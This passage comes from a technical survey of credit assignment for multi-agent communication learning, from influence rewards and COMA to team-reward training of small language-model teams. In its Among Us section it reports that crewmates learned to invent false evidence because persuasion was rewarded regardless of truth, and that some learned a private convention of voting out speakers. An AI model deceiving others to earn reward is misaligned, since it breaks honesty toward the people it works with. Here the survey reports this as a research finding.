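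### Rewarding influence

Another approach rewards the sender for changing what others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agent $k$ the influence reward

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\, p(a_j \mid m_k, s_j) \;\|\; p(a_j \mid s_j) \,\right],$$

where $s_j$ is what agent $j$ sees. Each term is the KL divergence between $j$'s action probabilities given the message and its average probabilities over the messages $k$ might have sent.

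The agents played Cleanup and Harvest, two games in which apples run out unless the group cooperates. Each agent learned its movements only from its own environment reward, and its messages from a mixture of that reward and an influence reward. For most of training, teams with the influence reward collected more apples than teams that learned their messages from the environment reward alone. In Cleanup, the best results came from training messages on the influence reward alone.

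Jaques and colleagues argue that influence of this kind has to be helpful, because a receiver trained on its own reward will change its behaviour only if the message helps it earn more. In their data, agents that were influenced more did earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, so receivers seem to have acted on messages selectively.

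But the argument assumes that receivers keep learning and meet the same senders again. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments, receivers that no longer learned kept acting on false messages, which lowered their returns.

Influence rewards can also fail to start communication. Eccles and colleagues tried one in the digit task, and none of 50 runs succeeded. In Treasure Hunt it brought no significant improvement. They point out that a sender can maximise its influence over a given listener by choosing symbols that provoke a reaction, regardless of what the sender observes, so the listener has nothing to learn from them.

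### Speakers that already know a language

Pretrained language models respond to messages from the start, which removes much of the difficulty of having speakers and listeners learn at the same time. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) goes further and freezes the listener, so only the speakers have to learn. Several speakers see a scene from different viewpoints, and their shared reward is the probability that the listener assigns to the right answer.

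A shared reward does not show which messages helped, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) finds that few methods explicitly estimate a single message's contribution. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with a natural measure of that contribution, a text version of the game Among Us in which four crewmates try to identify one imposter. Between messages, the game polls each crewmate on whom it suspects. If $B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the true imposter, a speaker earns $B_t - B_{t'}$, the change since the previous poll. A separate listening loss trains each crewmate to name the imposter correctly.

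Crewmates trained with both the listening loss and the speaking reward won twice as often as those trained on the game's rewards alone. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss. Without it, even models that had first learned to identify the imposter soon went back to voting at random.

When all the crewmates trained at once, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. This won nearly every game against imposters that didn't know the rule. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others could not rely on a private convention.

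The speaking reward is stricter than the influence reward because agents get it only for moving others towards the right answer, but their messages don't have to be true. Crewmates often made up evidence against the real imposter, because a convincing false statement raised their teammates' suspicion just as well as an accurate one.

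## Keeping the team objective with less noise

A sender gets credit for helping a teammate only if its training signal includes that teammate's reward, but the shared return also adds noise from everyone else's rewards. Researchers have tried to reduce this noise in two ways. One is to train agents mostly on their own rewards at first and share more later. The other is to keep the team's reward throughout and remove the parts that the agent's action could not have changed.

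### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In this game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Copies of a single network controlled the five heroes, and OpenAI trained the network with PPO, mostly in games against its own latest version. Some rewards, such as those for winning or destroying a tower, went to every hero on the team. Others, such as the reward for collecting gold or the penalty for dying, went to one hero only.

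The researchers then mixed each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team's average reward $\bar{\rho}$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}.$$

They called $\tau$ the team spirit. At $\tau = 0$ each hero learns from its own reward, and at $\tau = 1$ all five learn from the team's average reward. In a team of $n$, an agent's own return has a weight of $1 - \tau + \tau/n$ in its gradient, and each teammate's return has a weight of $\tau/n$. The table shows these weights for a team of five.

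| Team spirit | Weight on own return | Weight on each teammate's return | Gain to teammates that offsets a loss of 1 | Episodes needed, relative to individual returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No gain is large enough | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

The last column is for an action that affects only the agent's own return, and it assumes that the agents' returns are independent and equally noisy. A team spirit of 0.3 adds almost no noise, but it changes the objective a great deal. If sending a message carries a penalty of 0.1, the message has to raise the teammates' total return by more than 1.27 before the gradient makes sending it more likely. The agents follow the team gradient only at $\tau = 1$.

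OpenAI Five started with a team spirit of 0.3 and ended at 1.0. Berner and colleagues write that the team's success was always the real goal, and that a lower value reduced the variance of the gradient while heroes were still learning to fight. In a second training run, called Rerun, they kept the value at 0.3 for the first 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to raise it to 1.0, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's skill level first.

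Berner and colleagues also compared fixed values of team spirit in smaller runs. They measured skill on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Agents learned fastest with a team spirit of 0 up to a score of about 125, but with 0.5 by 150 and 175. The researchers expected 1.0 to be best later in training, but these runs stopped too early to show it. Rerun had already reached 210 when its team spirit began to rise. The comparison therefore supports starting low, but not any particular schedule for the increase.

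Heroes on the same team see almost the same information, so we can learn little about communication from these results. Starting with low team spirit could harm a communication gate. If messages are penalized, the gate may close while team spirit is low and be slow to reopen later. ECNet avoids this by training its gate on the shared return from the start.

### Difference rewards

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked more generally how to reward each learner in a system so that the learners, each pursuing its own reward, raise a given measure of the whole system's performance. They wanted to avoid outcomes like the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone's self-interest leaves everyone worse off.

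Their later work led to difference rewards. Agent $i$ receives the team's reward minus what the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$, such as standing still:

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions, which stay the same in both terms. Amato describes a version that removes the agent from the team.

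Suppose robots 1 and 2 earn the team a reward of 4 if they both push a heavy box, and robot 3 earns the team a reward of 10 if it delivers a parcel. Each robot acts with probability 0.5 and otherwise waits. Robot 1's default action is waiting, and the four combinations of its teammates' choices are equally likely.

| Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Team reward if robot 1 pushes | Team reward if it waits | Difference reward if it pushes | Difference reward if it waits |
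|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pushes | delivers | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| pushes | waits | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| waits | delivers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| waits | waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Pushing raises the average by 2 under either signal, so with a logistic policy the expected update is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ in both cases. The subtracted term is the same whether robot 1 pushes or waits, so it cancels as a baseline does. This holds only if the teammates choose their actions without knowing agent $i$'s current action, as in a Dec-POMDP.

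The noise is very different, however.

| Signal for robot 1 | Expected update | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.5 | 15.75 |
| Team reward minus its average of 6 | 0.5 | 6.75 |
| Difference reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Team reward minus its average over robot 1's own actions | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Robot 3's delivery adds 10 to both terms of the difference reward, so the parcel's reward cancels completely. An ordinary baseline removes only the average of that reward.

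The choice of default action doesn't affect the expected update in this game, but it can affect the noise. If robot 1 pushes 90% of the time, the variance of its update is 0.04 if the default is waiting and 0.62 if it is pushing. When the default is pushing, robot 1 learns only from its rare decisions to wait, and each of those produces a large update.

Difference rewards also require knowing what the team would have earned if an agent had acted differently. To work this out, the designer needs either the reward function or a simulator that can return to the same state, and the simulator has to run one extra time for each agent.

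### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, let a learned critic answer the question instead. Their method, called COMA, gives agent $i$ the advantage

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a')).$$

COMA changes the difference reward in two ways. The critic's $Q$ estimates the whole return that follows the joint action, so the comparison includes later rewards. COMA also needs no default action, because it averages over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. It is the last row of the table for the three-robot example, with a variance of 0.25. All of that variance comes from robot 2, whose choice determines whether pushing is worth 4 or 0.

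The subtracted sum doesn't depend on the action agent $i$ took, so the expected gradient stays the same. Kuba and colleagues later proved that, with this baseline, their bound on the noise teammates add doesn't depend on the team's size. The gradient can still be wrong if the critic's estimate of $Q$ is wrong. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, assuming the critic has a suitable form and learns much faster than the policies.

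The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of agent $i$. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs instead of one for each of the 100,000 joint actions.

The researchers tested COMA in StarCraft battles in which each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. Every agent received the same reward, which was the damage dealt minus half the damage taken, with bonuses for kills and for winning. StarCraft can't easily return to an earlier state, so the researchers could not have calculated difference rewards by simulation. The table gives average win rates over 35 runs.

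| Battle | Separate critics | Central critic, state values | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 47% | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 67% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 18% | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 36% | 39% | 47% |

Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of the counterfactual baseline, since both methods learn $Q$ with a central critic. The baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every battle except the one with wraiths. Giving the critic a view of the whole battle made a larger difference than the baseline in three of the four battles. In the battle with dragoons and zealots, a simple hand-written rule won 63% of the time, more often than the average COMA team.

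### Dr.Reinforce and delayed benefits

A joint $Q$ is hard to learn because its training targets include its own changing estimates. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, avoid it by going back to rewards. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, runs REINFORCE on the sum of an agent's difference rewards, each of which averages over the agent's possible actions as COMA does:

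$$\Delta G_{i,t} = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \Big[ R(s_{t+l}, \mathbf{a}_{t+l}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s_{t+l})\, R(s_{t+l}, (\mathbf{a}_{-i,t+l}, b)) \Big].$$

If the reward function is unknown, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a central network to predict each reward from the state and the joint action. This is ordinary regression on rewards the team has received.

They compared both versions with COMA, REINFORCE on the team reward, and two other methods, running each ten times. In one task, rovers on a 10×10 grid had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. In the other, predators earned a team reward whenever one of them was within one cell of a randomly moving prey.

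Dr.Reinforce with the true reward function learned good policies at every team size. With three rovers, Dr.ReinforceR matched it and COMA also learned easily. Both fell behind as the team grew, though Dr.ReinforceR stayed ahead of COMA and REINFORCE. In the predator task, Dr.ReinforceR came close to Dr.Reinforce, while COMA did worse than plain REINFORCE with five and eight predators. Castellini and colleagues found that COMA's critic made larger errors than Dr.ReinforceR's reward network. A counterfactual baseline makes such errors more harmful because it uses the critic's values for actions that the agents rarely try. Castellini and colleagues tuned every method's learning rates with only three agents, which may also have hurt some methods more than others in larger teams.

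"Difference Rewards Policy Gradients" presents a proof that Dr.Reinforce has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE on the team reward. This is true for one-step episodes, but not in general. The terms subtracted for later steps depend on later states, which the agent's present action helps determine, so they are not a valid baseline for that action.

The error has a large effect on messages. Suppose a sender decides at step 1 whether to send a report, and sends it half the time. At step 2, a receiver earns the team a reward of 10 if it got the report and 0 otherwise.

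1. REINFORCE on the team's return compares 10 with 0, so the expected update for sending is $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$.
2. Dr.Reinforce asks what the team would have earned at step 2 if the sender had acted differently at step 2. By then the receiver already has the report, so the answer is still 10. The sender's difference reward is $10 - 10 = 0$, and so is its expected update.
3. COMA compares the values of sending and staying silent at step 1. The later reward is part of those values, so the expected update is again 2.5.

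The same holds for any delayed benefit. At each later step, an agent's difference reward averages to zero over its own possible actions, whatever state the team has reached, so the expected update credits an action only for its effect on the immediate reward. With a learned reward network, the loss of delayed credit depends on the network's accuracy. If the network always output zero, Dr.ReinforceR would be ordinary REINFORCE, which does credit delayed effects, but that credit disappears as the network's predictions improve.

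The problem may not show up in Castellini and colleagues' tasks. A short-sighted policy can do well in them because a rover that moves towards an uncovered landmark usually improves the team's reward at once. One could fix the bias by subtracting the counterfactual term only from the current reward, but this would remove the noise from only one step of the return.

### Leaving out unaffected teammates

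Partial reward decoupling drops the rewards of teammates that an agent cannot affect. Freed and colleagues proved that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the algorithm identifies those teammates correctly. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kapoor, Freed and colleagues, 2024) combines the method with multi-agent PPO.

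Their algorithm learns who affects whom while it trains. A critic predicts each agent's individual return from everyone's states and actions, and it gives every teammate an attention weight. The weight $w_{ji}$ controls how much agent $i$'s action contributes to the prediction for agent $j$. If the weight is close to zero, the critic can predict agent $j$'s return without knowing what agent $i$ did. Agent $i$ then leaves $j$ out, and the reward in its advantage changes from the team total to

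$$\sum_{j \,:\, w_{ji} \ge \epsilon} r_{j,t},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. A second critic supplies the baseline for this smaller sum. The original version needed a number of critic evaluations that grew with the square of the team's size, and this one needs one per agent.

A "soft" version skips the threshold and multiplies each teammate's reward by its weight, giving $\sum_j w_{ji}\, r_{j,t}$. This no longer preserves the team gradient. Suppose a message raises a teammate's reward by 3, incurs a penalty of 0.5 for the sender and has an attention weight of 0.1. The sender gets credit of only 0.3, which is less than the penalty, so it learns to stay silent. With a threshold below 0.1, the thresholded version would count the full 3.

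Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions on seven tasks, including three StarCraft battles, with five runs each. The soft version did best on all but one, where agents have to stand on pressure plates. QMIX, a method that learns to combine the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team, did better there. Both versions generally did better than ordinary multi-agent PPO and COMA.

The clearest test was a collision task with 24 agents in three groups of eight, where agents lost points only for colliding with members of their own group. The critic's attention weights matched this reward structure: they were substantial within groups and close to zero between them. Leaving out the other two groups reduces the number of rewards in an agent's signal from 24 to 8. If the returns are independent, this cuts the episodes needed to about a third.

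They also measured the noise directly. At regular points in training, they collected 100 batches of data from the same policies and calculated the gradient from each batch with and without decoupling. In the three tasks they measured, decoupling avoided most of the large spikes in variance that appeared with ordinary PPO.

The method needs individual rewards to choose from. For tasks with a single team reward, Kapoor and colleagues divide the team's return among the agents in proportion to the average attention each agent's actions receive. This improved on ordinary PPO in their tests, but they describe the division as a heuristic, and it isn't guaranteed to preserve the team gradient.

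Decoupling also helps little when most agents affect one another, as is likely in traffic junction. Broadcast messages make such mutual influence more common. Once receivers respond to an agent's broadcasts, that agent's learning signal should include all of their rewards, even when the receivers are too far away for its other actions to affect them. If the attention weights are slow to reflect that a message has become useful, the algorithm may keep leaving out the rewards it leads to.

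### When the action is a message

Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, apply COMA's idea to messages. In their method, called MACC, each agent has one policy for actions and another for short binary messages, which arrive one step later. The counterfactual question is what the team could have expected if this agent had sent something else while its teammates' messages stayed the same. The advantage of sending $m_i$ is

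$$A^{\text{msg}}_i = Q^{\text{msg}}(m_i, \mathbf{m}_{-i}) - \sum_{m'} \pi_i(m' \mid h_i)\, Q^{\text{msg}}(m', \mathbf{m}_{-i}).$$

One could train a critic to estimate $Q^{\text{msg}}$ directly, but the value of a message changes whenever the receivers change how they respond to it. MACC instead calculates it from the receivers' current policies:

1. A central critic learns the value of joint actions, $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, as in COMA.
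2. For each message the sender could have sent, the algorithm feeds that message into the receivers' policies and reads off the probabilities of their next actions.
3. It weights the critic's values by these probabilities: $Q^{\text{msg}}(\mathbf{m}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}_{t+1}, \mathbf{m})\, Q(s_{t+1}, \mathbf{a})$.
4. If a message can also change what its receivers say next, the algorithm adds the discounted value of those later messages, working backwards from the end of the episode.

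Suppose the scout from the earlier examples sees prey on the left, and the team earns 1 if the receiver goes left. The receiver does so with probability 0.73 after the symbol for "left" and 0.27 after the symbol for "right". If the scout sends each symbol half the time, the baseline is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.23 and −0.23. Neither advantage depends on which way the receiver went in that episode, so its random choice adds no noise. If the receiver ignores messages, both symbols have a value of 0.5 and the scout learns nothing.

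Vanneste and colleagues add an optional "social loss" to make receivers pay attention to messages. It rewards receivers for changing their action probabilities when one bit of a message flips. This works much like the listening loss of Eccles and colleagues and changes the objective in the same way.

MACC needs a lot of information during training, including every agent's policy and observations. The exact calculation also covers every combination of the receivers' actions. If each receiver has five actions, three receivers have 125 combinations and ten have almost 10 million. Vanneste and colleagues tried two estimates that take less computation. One samples everyone's actions. The other averages exactly over one agent's actions while sampling the rest, and repeats this for each agent in turn.

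They tested the method in a simulated two-dimensional world where agents have to reach target landmarks that only a teammate can identify. In one scenario, a speaker guides three listeners, and in another, a broker has to pass on the speaker's messages. The comparison includes MADDPG, which gives each agent its own central critic. The table shows average rewards at the end of training, where values closer to zero are better.

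| Scenario | MACC | MACC without social loss | COMA | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −14.1 | −14.0 | −28.2 | −25.2 |
| Two agents that guide each other | −14.6 | −14.4 | −56.0 | −37.8 |
| Speaker and three listeners | −14.0 | −21.2 | −30.5 | −37.6 |
| Speaker, broker and listener | −23.9 | −33.7 | −33.8 | −34.2 |

MACC did much better than COMA in all four, but the counterfactual for messages may not explain the whole gap. When two agents guide each other, COMA had to choose among 20 combinations of an action and a message, while MACC chose the two separately. The researchers also ran each method only five times and dropped its best and worst runs.

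In the broker scenario, MACC without the social loss did no better than COMA, and the agents never learned a working code. This suggests that counterfactual credit alone may not get receivers to start responding.

A second task tested larger teams. Each agent received a 0 or a 1, and all agents had to say whether everyone had received the same number. Random guessing is right half the time. With six agents, the exact method scored 0.98 out of 1, the estimate that takes one agent at a time scored 0.90, and simple sampling scored 0.82. Without the social loss, the exact method scored 0.74.

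*Ask on Demand* uses reruns to estimate a similar difference without a critic. This avoids errors in learned values but, like computing difference rewards with a simulator, requires a task that can be reset to an earlier moment.

### Plain team rewards in benchmarks

All these methods have to do better than giving every agent the team reward and subtracting a learned baseline. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks in which all agents received identical rewards. They tuned each algorithm separately for each family of tasks and ran it five times. The table shows the highest average returns during training for four policy gradient methods, all trained for the same number of steps. The first two are versions of A2C, an actor-critic method.

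| Task | A2C, separate critics | A2C, central critic | PPO, central critic | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −12.6 | −10.7 | −10.7 | −30.4 |
| StarCraft, 8 units | 18.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Foraging, 4 agents and 5 items | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 26.3 | 32.5 | 49.4 | 1.2 |

COMA came close to the best methods in this StarCraft battle but was among the weakest on most other tasks. In the warehouse, where robots earn a reward only for a completed delivery, it learned almost nothing. Papoudakis and colleagues report very high variance in its counterfactual advantage, which was meant to reduce noise. The baseline removes the noise of teammates' actions only if the critic can estimate each action's value, and rare rewards give the critic little to learn from.

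This reverses part of the original COMA result. A2C with a central critic is essentially the method Foerster and colleagues called central-V (the second column of their StarCraft table), and COMA beat it there by 4 to 17 percentage points. Dense rewards for damage may have made COMA's critic easier to train in those battles. The two comparisons also used different code and tuning, which can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

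Plain team rewards did well partly because the teams were small, so teammates added little noise. Most teams had two to four agents, and none had more than ten. Newer results suggest that this advantage fades as teams grow. In Yang and Liu's 2026 experiments, PPO on a team reward kept up with their guided method with two agents but fell far behind with ten. Le and Ta's method, also from 2026, tries to keep the benefit of the team total with less noise by tracing, step by step, which rewards each agent could have influenced. Teams of language models can use another kind of baseline, the rewards of other teams that attempted the same problem.

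Vanneste and colleagues also tested MACC on the task with a speaker and a listener, where it scored −14.1. In Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark, A2C scored −10.7 on the same task with a central critic and −12.6 with separate critics, without using counterfactuals. The scores are not directly comparable, because Papoudakis and colleagues tuned their algorithms on this task and reported the best point in training. MADDPG scored −13.6 in their tests but −25.2 in Vanneste and colleagues'. Still, MACC's large lead over COMA is weak evidence that messages need counterfactual credit, because COMA was a poor baseline for this task. A better test would compare MACC with a well-tuned central critic on the same code, with enough listeners for the noise to matter.

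## Team rewards for groups of language models

When the agents are language models, an action is a piece of text. A counterfactual baseline like COMA's needs a value for every alternative action, and even a ten-word message has too many alternatives to evaluate. Most researchers therefore get a baseline by letting several teams attempt the same problem and comparing their rewards.

### From a team reward to a token

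A language model writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Let $c_t$ be the text the model has in front of it when it writes token $a_t$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be all the tokens that the members of a team write in an episode. The log-probability of the episode is again a sum, with one term per token, so the REINFORCE gradient for a team reward $R$ is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) \Big].$$

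Message tokens count in this sum the same way as tokens in an agent's private reasoning or final answer, so the sender gets credit for a helpful message without backpropagation through the channel.

In s3, the method that Jha and colleagues developed for teams of small language models, an update has five steps.

1. Eight teams attempt the same problem independently.
2. Each team $g$ receives one reward, $R_g$.
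3. Training computes the team-relative advantage, $A_g = (R_g - \bar{R})/(\sigma_R + \epsilon)$, where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Every token that any member of team $g$ wrote gets the advantage $A_g$. Text that an agent only read, such as instructions or a teammate's message, gets none, because otherwise agents would learn to reproduce what their teammates write.
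5. Training averages over the tokens $\mathcal{T}_g$ that team $g$ wrote to get the team's loss, $L_g$, and then averages $L_g$ over all the teams in the batch:

$$L_g = -\frac{A_g}{|\mathcal{T}_g|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_g} \rho_t\, m_t.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. If the policy hasn't changed since, the gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, as in REINFORCE. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for tokens whose probability has changed more than fivefold and 1 for the rest.

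If one team in eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Every token from the successful team then gets an advantage of 2.65, and every token from the other teams gets −0.38.

This is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training single models, with a team in place of a single response. The mean includes the team's own reward, but that does little harm. If $\bar{R}_{-g}$ is the average reward of the other teams and $G$ is the number of teams, then

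$$R_g - \bar{R} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\left(R_g - \bar{R}_{-g}\right).$$

The other teams' rewards do not depend on what team $g$ did, so they form a valid baseline. With eight teams, the expected gradient shrinks by only an eighth. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ has a larger effect because it gives extra weight to problems on which the teams' rewards differ little. If all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the problem has no effect on training.

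Comparing teams removes the noise caused by a problem's difficulty, since a hard problem lowers all eight rewards, but it doesn't show which member of a team deserves the credit. In the example, a useless message from the successful team gets the same 2.65 as the message that led to the success, and the two can be distinguished only over many teams.

### Best, mean or sum

The s3 reward depends on the best result in the team:

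$$R = S \left( 1 - \lambda \min\left(1, \frac{\sum_i |\tau_i|}{nL}\right) \right).$$

$S$ is 1 if at least one of the $n$ agents reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens agent $i$ wrote, $L$ is each agent's token allowance, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A successful team therefore receives a reward between 0.75 and 1. A failed team receives 0 however much it wrote, because a token penalty would reward failing teams for giving up early.

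Messages carry no separate penalty, but their tokens count towards the total. A team that uses 10% of its allowance instead of 12% gains only 0.005 in reward, but this difference can still have a large effect on training. If all eight teams succeed, four using 10% and four using 12%, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, the same as if four teams had succeeded and four had failed. Once teams succeed reliably, most of the remaining training signal comes from differences in token use, so teams learn to write less and send fewer redundant messages.

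Jha and colleagues don't use the sum of the agents' results as the team reward because it would favour larger teams just for their size. They also avoid the mean because it would reward each agent for being right itself, which they expect would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus.

The difference between best and mean depends on how reliable the teammates are. Suppose each of four agents is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The table shows how much the expected team reward, excluding the token penalty, rises if one agent goes from wrong to right.

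| Chance that each teammate is right | Best result | Mean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.25 |

If the team's reward is the best result among its agents, an agent's own answer affects the reward only when all its teammates fail. This gives a strong training signal while success is rare, but once one agent is usually right, there is almost no incentive for all of them to be right.

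For teams of equal size, the sum and the mean give the same advantages, because dividing by $\sigma_R$ cancels the factor of $n$. All the training teams in s3 had four agents, so the argument against the sum would apply only if teams of different sizes trained together.

The researchers did not train teams on the mean or the sum, so their results do not show that the best result is a better objective than either. They also did not test averaged returns directly, because s3 uses a single team reward.

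### Sharing private numbers

In the first of two tasks, each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, written in words. The team has to list all four numbers in ascending order and succeeds if any agent submits the right list. The agents are copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They have no leader, roles or turn order. An agent can message one teammate or all of them at any time, but it has to call a tool to read messages from others.

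As in the Secret task, an agent does not benefit directly from sending its own number. Jha and colleagues therefore compared the team reward with an individual reward, which an agent earns only when its own list is correct. A third group learned by imitation, training on everything that successful teams wrote and ignoring failures. Each version trained for 200 updates, with eight teams working on each of 32 problems per update, and then attempted 32 new problems six times.

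| Training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1.6% | 93.2% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 1.6% | 34.9% |
| Individual reward | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Imitation also reinforces messages for their effect on the team, but it is close to REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. It reinforces whatever successful teams do, including repeated messages, and learns nothing from failures. The 58-point gap suggests that comparing teams helps a great deal, although the imitation version also had no token penalty.

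During training, the team reward produced a working routine. Early on, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number, and most of the rest exchanged direct messages. In a few teams, every agent broadcast its number once. During the first 100 updates, these teams succeeded 30 percentage points more often than teams that held conversations about the same problem. The advantage compares teams on the same problem, so it reinforced the broadcasts. By the end, about 80% of teams used one broadcast per agent, and almost no agent read its messages before sending its own number.

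The prompt had shown an example of a broadcast, so the agents did not invent the idea, but they did have to learn to use it reliably. The remaining failures were mostly copying errors. In 71% of failed teams in the second half of training, an agent had all four numbers but wrote one incorrectly.

### When silence pays

By contrast, the share of agents with individual rewards that read their messages before sending anything rose to 48%, and many never sent a message. In 74% of failed teams in the second half of training, at least one agent had sent no messages.

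Jha and colleagues compared agents working on the same problem during the last 50 updates. Agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for those that did, but teams with a silent agent succeeded 6.1 percentage points less often. They call this a social dilemma, in which all agents would do better if everyone shared, but each does better by waiting for the others to share.

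At least part of the gap arises because an agent's silence lowers its teammates' success. An agent that withholds its number can still collect the other three, while its teammates can complete their lists only by guessing. The comparison therefore does not prove that silence helps the silent agent. Whatever the cause, a disproportionate share of the agents with correct answers are silent, and REINFORCE makes whatever those agents did more likely.

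The agents do not seem to have deliberately withheld information. Their prompt, the same one used in the team version, told them that they shared a reward. Silent agents mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their turns and planned to send their number in 47%. Incoming messages seem to have distracted many of them. Late in training, 54% of agents whose first turn ended with a notification never sent a message, compared with 16% of the others. With the team reward, agents learned to think for about 65 words instead of several hundred before acting, so they sent their numbers before any notification could arrive.

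The way training normalised the individual reward also discouraged sharing, because it compared each agent with all 32 agents on the same problem, including its own teammates. If only one agent in the eight teams submits the right list, the advantages, ignoring the token cost, are as follows.

| Reward | The agent that was right | Its three teammates | Each of the other 28 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
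| Team | 2.65 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Individual | 5.57 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

This agent needed its three teammates' numbers to succeed. Under the individual reward, the teammates' messages get an advantage of −0.18. If they had sent nothing and no agent had been right, every agent's advantage would have been zero. Training therefore slightly discourages a message because it helped a teammate succeed.

A baseline must not depend on the agent's own action, but this one does, because an agent's messages affect its teammates' rewards, which are part of the mean. Before the division by $\sigma_R$, each teammate's return has a weight of −1/32 in the agent's expected gradient, so the agents were slightly competitive rather than merely self-interested. Computing the baseline from only the other seven teams would avoid this.

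The individual reward is also sparser, because when one agent is right, it reinforces only that agent's tokens, while the team reward reinforces the tokens of all four. These differences may have lowered the 12.5% somewhat. But even with a cleaner individual reward, a sender would get no direct credit for sharing its number, so much of the gap would probably remain.

### Searching a maze

In the second task, four agents each search their own copy of a maze for the exit. Every junction has three doors, and the corridors between junctions are ten moves long. The maze has 391 rooms, 27 of which are dead ends, and one of the dead ends is the exit. A full search can take 780 moves, usually more than an agent can make with its 8,192 tokens. The team succeeds, and the episode ends, as soon as one agent reaches the exit.

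The agents were copies of Qwen3-1.7B. Before reinforcement learning, they learned from scripted demonstrations in which explorers announced the branch they were taking and reported those they had finished. Jha and colleagues also trained solo agents on matching demonstrations without messages. They tested the solo agents in groups of four that worked separately, and counted a group as successful if any of its agents found the exit.

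| Training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Solo agents, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Team reward, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Solo agents, no demonstrations | 12.0% | 15.1% |

Agents did equally well here with team and individual rewards. According to the researchers, this is because any agent can reach the exit alone, so its teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. This is a better explanation for why agents would read messages than for why they would send them. Announcing a branch helps the sender by keeping teammates out of it. Reporting a dead end mainly helps the others, who are rivals under individual rewards because only the first agent to reach the exit earns anything.

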